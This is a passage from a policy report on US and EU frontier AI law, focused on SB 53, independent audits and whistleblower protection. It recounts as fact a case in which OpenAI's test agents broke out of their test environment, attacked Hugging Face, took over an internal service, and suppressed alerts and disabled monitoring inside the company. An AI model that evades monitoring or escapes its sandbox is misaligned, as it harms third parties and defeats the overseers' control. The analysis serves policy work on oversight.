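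Neither claim is certain to succeed. OpenAI can point out that it had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for years, as Bonta himself says, so people who read its statements knew the technology was dangerous. Bonta would reply that a warning about the technology doesn't excuse a false assurance about the safeguards. Against the nuisance claim, OpenAI could say that the attack harmed a few companies rather than the public, and that it has since rebuilt its test environment. Bonta answers that any computer connected to the internet could be the next target. The 80 cases support his argument because they suggest that the danger is continuing.

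### Where the evidence came from

Bonta could accuse OpenAI of making misleading promises because it had publicly described its sandboxes as secure and its monitoring as robust. Without those statements, he could still have argued that its tests were a nuisance. This supports the view that publication makes promises enforceable, but companies were making such assurances long before SB 53, and Bonta's introduction doesn't tie OpenAI's assurances to documents that the law required.

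The Midas Project could build its February complaint by comparing two of OpenAI's documents because OpenAI had admitted a weakness in one of them, but nobody could have discovered the Hugging Face attack by reading the assurances more closely. The public learned of the break-in from its victim. OpenAI chose to disclose who was responsible and that there had been warnings in May and June. The figure of 80 came from what OpenAI told an office that could compel it to answer. No public document that SB 53 requires had revealed any of this.

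Each of these sources could easily have failed. Hugging Face has its own security team and detected the agents within days. A smaller organisation might have missed them, or fixed the damage without telling anyone. OpenAI might have traced the attack to its own agents and told only Hugging Face and the police. Bonta's subpoena came after both companies had told the public about the attack.

The suit also shows that a company's disclosures can be used against it. Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's own October disclosure that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, as well as a research report OpenAI published a month later on how hard capable models are to supervise. Bonta would have had much less to quote from a developer that had suffered the same failures and kept quiet. Arnold and Llerena had warned of this in July, writing that under voluntary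 reporting the companies that share information face more scrutiny than those that don't. A company's lawyer might conclude from the case that the company should promise less about its safeguards and publish less about their failures.

A duty to report would change that advice, because a company that kept quiet would also be breaking the law. But companies would still have an incentive to make weaker promises. The law could remove that incentive only by requiring some precautions whether or not a company had promised them, and in August OpenAI asked California for something similar.

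### OpenAI's proposal to strengthen SB 53

OpenAI had opposed SB 53 before it became law. On 21 August, a month after announcing the attack, its global affairs team asked California to toughen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). The company wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen their cybersecurity throughout a model's development. It used "serious incident" to mean conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. Constantin notes that no other major lab had called for changes to the law.

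The proposal can be read as serving OpenAI's commercial interests. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which specialises in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, that smaller developers could not easily afford the monitoring staff and technology, so the rules could become a "moat" that protected OpenAI from competition. OpenAI had made a similar argument in a 2025 letter to Governor Newsom, when it was asking for fewer state requirements: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

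Kimura also accepts that the protections may be necessary even if they create a moat. The moat would be narrow as long as the new duties applied only to large developers, which could presumably pay for monitoring. It would be wider if California extended them to every frontier developer. OpenAI had also just started paying for stronger controls, so a law requiring them would cost it less than it would cost its largest rivals.

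For outsiders, the proposed definition matters more than the motive. It clearly covers the attack on Hugging Face, without requiring an injury or proof of deception. It may not cover earlier events. In late June the agents took over a service that belonged to OpenAI, so they bypassed no third party's controls. That takeover might still count if a regulator accepted that agents able to do this "could" do the same to somebody else. The definition might also exclude the hijacking of the German website if the agents took nothing confidential.

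The proposal is also more about what developers should do than about whom they should tell. Neither Constantin nor Quiroz-Gutierrez reports any request that companies publish what their monitoring finds. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Staff looked into it and let the test continue, and nobody outside the company knew about the alert until OpenAI described it two months later.

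## Independent audits and whistleblower protection

Some of OpenAI's staff knew about the alert of 27 June while the agents were still active, and anyone allowed to read the logs could have seen it. An auditor or a worried employee could have told people outside the company weeks before OpenAI did. Several recent laws try to make such disclosure more likely by providing for independent audits and protecting staff who report dangers. Both measures matter to outsiders to the extent that they make a developer's published documents easier to use in an objection.

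### What the laws require of auditors

Illinois is the first US state to require audits of frontier developers, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a client note by the law firm DLA Piper. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety.

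The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published under the act. The audit covers the act's entire section on frameworks, transparency reports, misleading statements and redactions. On a plain reading, the auditor must therefore check whether the developer's redactions were necessary, which nobody has to do under SB 53.

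The auditor must judge whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviation and the reason for it, assess the developer's internal controls, and explain what information the audit relied on. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the whole report.

But the developer makes the redactions, and state officials receive the same redacted copy as everyone else. DLA Piper notes that no Illinois agency has an explicit right to the full text. If a company redacted an embarrassing finding as a trade secret, the attorney general might have to sue to read it.

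California took a looser approach in the two laws it passed in September 2026. By January 2028, a state agency must start designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. No developer has to hire one, according to the bill text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the arrangement a "voluntary flexible framework". The organisations may take payment from the companies they assess. Each must report yearly to the state on its methods, funding and governance, but need not include its findings about any company.

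The other law covers auditors more generally. From 2029, anyone who audits a company's controls for complying with state AI law must join a public register, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A registered auditor must give the company a report listing deficiencies, remedies and any "material gaps" in the evidence or access. The company doesn't have to show the report to anyone. An analysis of SB 813 for the California State Assembly opens with a quotation praising audits because they "move important questions about our lives and collective values into public dialogue". Neither of the laws California enacted requires an auditor's findings to be made public.

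A California law on companion chatbots, which Newsom signed the same month, requires operators to undergo independent child safety audits (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). So legislators were willing to impose audits on AI companies, but not on frontier developers for catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act originally required a yearly independent audit and a published, redacted report, but the amendments that Governor Hochul signed in March 2026 removed both, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes the change to months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence".

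The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), a bill introduced in May, would restore audits in a form more useful to outsiders than the Illinois version. The verifier would report on whether redactions were lawful, whether the developer's public statements were inconsistent with the findings, and where the framework was too unclear to assess. The verifier, rather than the developer, would publish the summary, and officials could inspect the full report.

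The EU's code of practice relies on outside testers more than on auditors. Developers that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed or they can't find a suitable evaluator. Developers still assess their own adherence to their frameworks.

| | Duty | Who chooses the auditor | What the public gets |
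|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act | Yearly audit from 2028 | Developer | Summary and redacted report |
| California's 2026 laws | None for frontier developers | Whoever commissions the audit | Details of the auditor, not the findings |
| New York's RAISE Act | None | No audit | Nothing |
| New York bill | Yearly verification | Developer, from a state-accredited list after 2028 | Verifier's summary |
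| EU code | Outside tests of the riskiest models, with exceptions | Developer | A summary, only if publication is necessary to deal with the risk |

### Reading an audit statement

No developer has yet had to publish an audit report under the Illinois act, so the power-grid company will have to serve as an example. Its framework promised two weeks of outside attacks and a limit of one success in ten. Its system card reported 200 attempts. Suppose the auditor's published summary reads as follows:

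"The company substantially complied with the act. We found one material deviation: outside testing lasted nine days instead of fourteen, which the company attributes to a scheduling conflict. We reviewed logs of 400 attempts. The company has redacted the results for each method of attack to protect public safety."

The researcher can now report a broken promise to the attorney general without having seen any logs. She also knows that the system card covered only half of the attempts, and can ask whether that made it misleading. She can infer that the success rate across all 400 attempts was probably within the limit, provided that the auditor counted them all. If more than 40 had succeeded, the company should have held the model back, and releasing it would have been a second material deviation, but the auditor reported only one.

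She still can't conclude that the model is safe. The company chose the limit of one in ten, and the auditor had no duty to say whether it was sensible. An annual audit could also appear most of a year after the release, and by then the company may have replaced the model.

An outsider would learn little about a company from a California auditor's signed statement, which certifies that the auditor followed the rules for auditors. The company could truthfully announce that it had a signed statement from a registered auditor while withholding a list of serious failings. From the announcement alone, the outsider could infer only that an audit had happened. She could look up the auditor in the register to see which standards it claims to apply, then ask the company for the report.

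An audit would probably have helped most in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, where OpenAI's reading of its framework prevailed because nobody else was required to interpret it. An auditor working under the Illinois act would have had to decide whether the missing safeguards deviated from the framework. The Midas Project would then have had an independent interpretation to accept or dispute.

### The case for verification and the objections to it

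The experts who advised California in 2025 wrote that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that independent verification was necessary to check what companies claim. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that quotes the passage, argues that without such verification, California may enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues recommended in November that California build a "verification ecosystem" and strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. They also want the state to ensure officials get enough information about serious incidents, and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. These are good aims, but they envision government bodies as the verifiers, so outsiders would benefit only indirectly unless those bodies also published their findings.

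One of several serious objections to audits is that there may not be enough people who can do them. Developers often want to hire the people who understand frontier models well enough to audit a developer. Dean Ball, who advised on the Carnegie report, has since joined OpenAI. California's bill would originally have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the final law bars them only during the audit.

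However, much of an auditor's work is simpler than testing a model. An ordinary accountant with access to contracts and calendars could find out whether outside specialists had two weeks or nine days for their tests. California lets licensed accountants meet many of the register's requirements by following their own professional standards. Checking the quality of the specialists' tests is much harder, and an audit that needed only accountants would not cover it.

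Auditors also depend on their clients. The Illinois act stops a developer from paying more for a good result, but not from hiring a more lenient auditor the following year. Financial audits in the United States have the same weakness, and after Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a public board to inspect the accountants. The New York bill would let the state accredit verifiers, revoke their accreditation and restrict their later employment. A draft federal bill that DLA Piper describes would have the government license and oversee them. California's register will let anyone report an auditor's misconduct, which gives outsiders a clearer route for complaining about a developer's auditor than about the developer, although the state doesn't have to investigate.

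Cost adds to auditors' dependence on developers. METR used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to run the company's models in its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. Few nonprofits could have paid that themselves, but any large developer easily could, since it is less than 0.1% of even the smallest one's revenue.

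Fees could also keep small auditors out. In 2025 the state agency estimated that an earlier version of California's register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations (2025). If 50 firms registered and their fees covered the whole cost, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A university research group would find that much harder to afford than a large accounting firm would.

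Developers worry about leaks, since an auditor who has seen one company's methods may audit a rival next. Illinois therefore lets developers require auditors to work on the premises and forbid them to take notes or keep copies. That protects secrets, but it could leave an auditor with little evidence if the company later disputed a finding. California's registered auditors must keep the documents that support their results for ten years.

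Another reason for companies to be cautious is that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, as the law firm Cooley (2026) warns its clients. Outsiders would hope to use audits in these ways. Cooley advises clients to review the role of legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers out of court. But a developer that follows this advice too eagerly might make its frankest discussions of risk hard for an auditor to obtain.

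### How much a clean report is worth

False assurance is the most difficult problem, because even an honest audit can miss things. Suppose a share b of developers have materially broken their frameworks, and an auditor detects a share d of the breaches and never reports one that didn't happen. The chance that a developer with a clean report has broken its framework is then:

- b(1 − d) ÷ (b(1 − d) + 1 − b)

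In a hypothetical case where one developer in five has broken its framework, a clean report from an auditor that catches 80% of breaches lowers the chance of a breach from 20% to about 5%. A clean report from an auditor that catches only 20% lowers it to about 17%. Both auditors would publish the same reassuring sentence, so readers could not tell from it which figure applies. Readers of real reports will face the same difficulty.

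*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four "assurance levels" to make the difference visible, ranging from time-limited audits of a system to continuous verification meant to work even if someone is trying to deceive the auditor. A yearly audit under the Illinois act looks closer to the bottom of that scale. The paper also finds that even the best current assessments do not use non-public information as extensively as is normal in older industries. The Illinois act should improve on that, and because auditors must describe what they reviewed, readers will have some basis for judging how thorough the audit was.

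A clean report also means little if the framework is too vague to violate, although the New York bill would at least require verifiers to point out the vagueness. An auditor also won't find a model's hidden aims by using tests that can't reveal them.

Developers can also use an audit to defend themselves in court. An early version of SB 813 would have given a developer a defence against injury claims if an approved body had certified its model, and a later draft turned this into a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. The final law makes an audit relevant but not conclusive, so someone injured by a model can still argue that the developer was careless.

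### Whom SB 53 protects

An employee can report things that an auditor never thought to ask about, while they are still happening. SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not prevent them from reporting to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, or punish them for doing so. To be protected, they need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

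A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue, seek a court order and recover legal fees, according to the legal blog WSGR Data Advisor. The law otherwise leaves enforcement to the attorney general. New York has no equivalent, because the March amendments removed the RAISE Act's whistleblower section. Cooley notes that the section had covered contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers as well as employees.

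The main criticism of SB 53's protections is that they cover too few people. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. For example, the definition of who is covered leaves out a contractor who labels dangerous outputs and an engineer on a product team who notices that a safety test was never run. They may well be the first to see a problem, and the company decides who is responsible for safety.

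California's general whistleblower law fills part of this gap. It protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the authorities or a manager. SB 53 makes it unlawful for a developer to break its published framework, so the product engineer could rely on this protection. The general law helps much less when nobody has broken a rule. "Illusion" therefore seems too strong for ordinary employees with evidence that a developer broke its framework, but fairer for contractors and for anyone worried about something the framework doesn't mention.

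Suppose an engineer on OpenAI's on-call team had thought on 27 June that the hacking test should stop. Her job would probably have made her a covered employee. But the agents' takeover of an internal software service falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so she might not have had reasonable cause to report a catastrophic risk. She would have had stronger grounds for a report if OpenAI's framework had promised to suspend a test in those circumstances, so a vague framework hampers staff as well as outsiders.

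If she had gone to the attorney general, the public would probably have heard about her report only as part of an anonymous total in the state's yearly digest. The report might become public if the attorney general sued the company, or if she filed a retaliation suit, which would normally be open to the public. SB 53 doesn't protect her for telling a journalist or a group like the Midas Project. Sending staff to officials first makes sense because an employee may not know which details would help an attacker. But if the attorney general did nothing, SB 53 would give her no protected way to tell anyone else.

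### A resignation at OpenAI

The staff whom outsiders hear from usually speak without whistleblower protection. In March 2026 Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. According to Michigan Public (2026), she said that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". She added that she was more concerned about the process than about particular executives, and that she had "deep respect" for Altman and the team. OpenAI replied that the agreement made its red lines clear: "no domestic surveillance and no autonomous weapons."

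SB 53's whistleblower section would have been little use to her. She worked on robotics rather than safety incidents, her concern was not clearly a catastrophic risk as the act defines it, and she spoke to the public. She had also already left OpenAI, so it could no longer dismiss or demote her.

Outsiders learned from her statement that a senior employee thought OpenAI had settled on its red lines too quickly, which they could not have learned from the published red lines themselves. That is one person's judgement, and she released no minutes or dates that would let anyone check it. But it gives outsiders specific questions to ask, such as who reviewed the agreement, how long they had and whether anyone objected. OpenAI defended the terms of the agreement in its reply but did not answer these questions, and SB 53 does not require developers to answer them in any of the documents they must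 publish.
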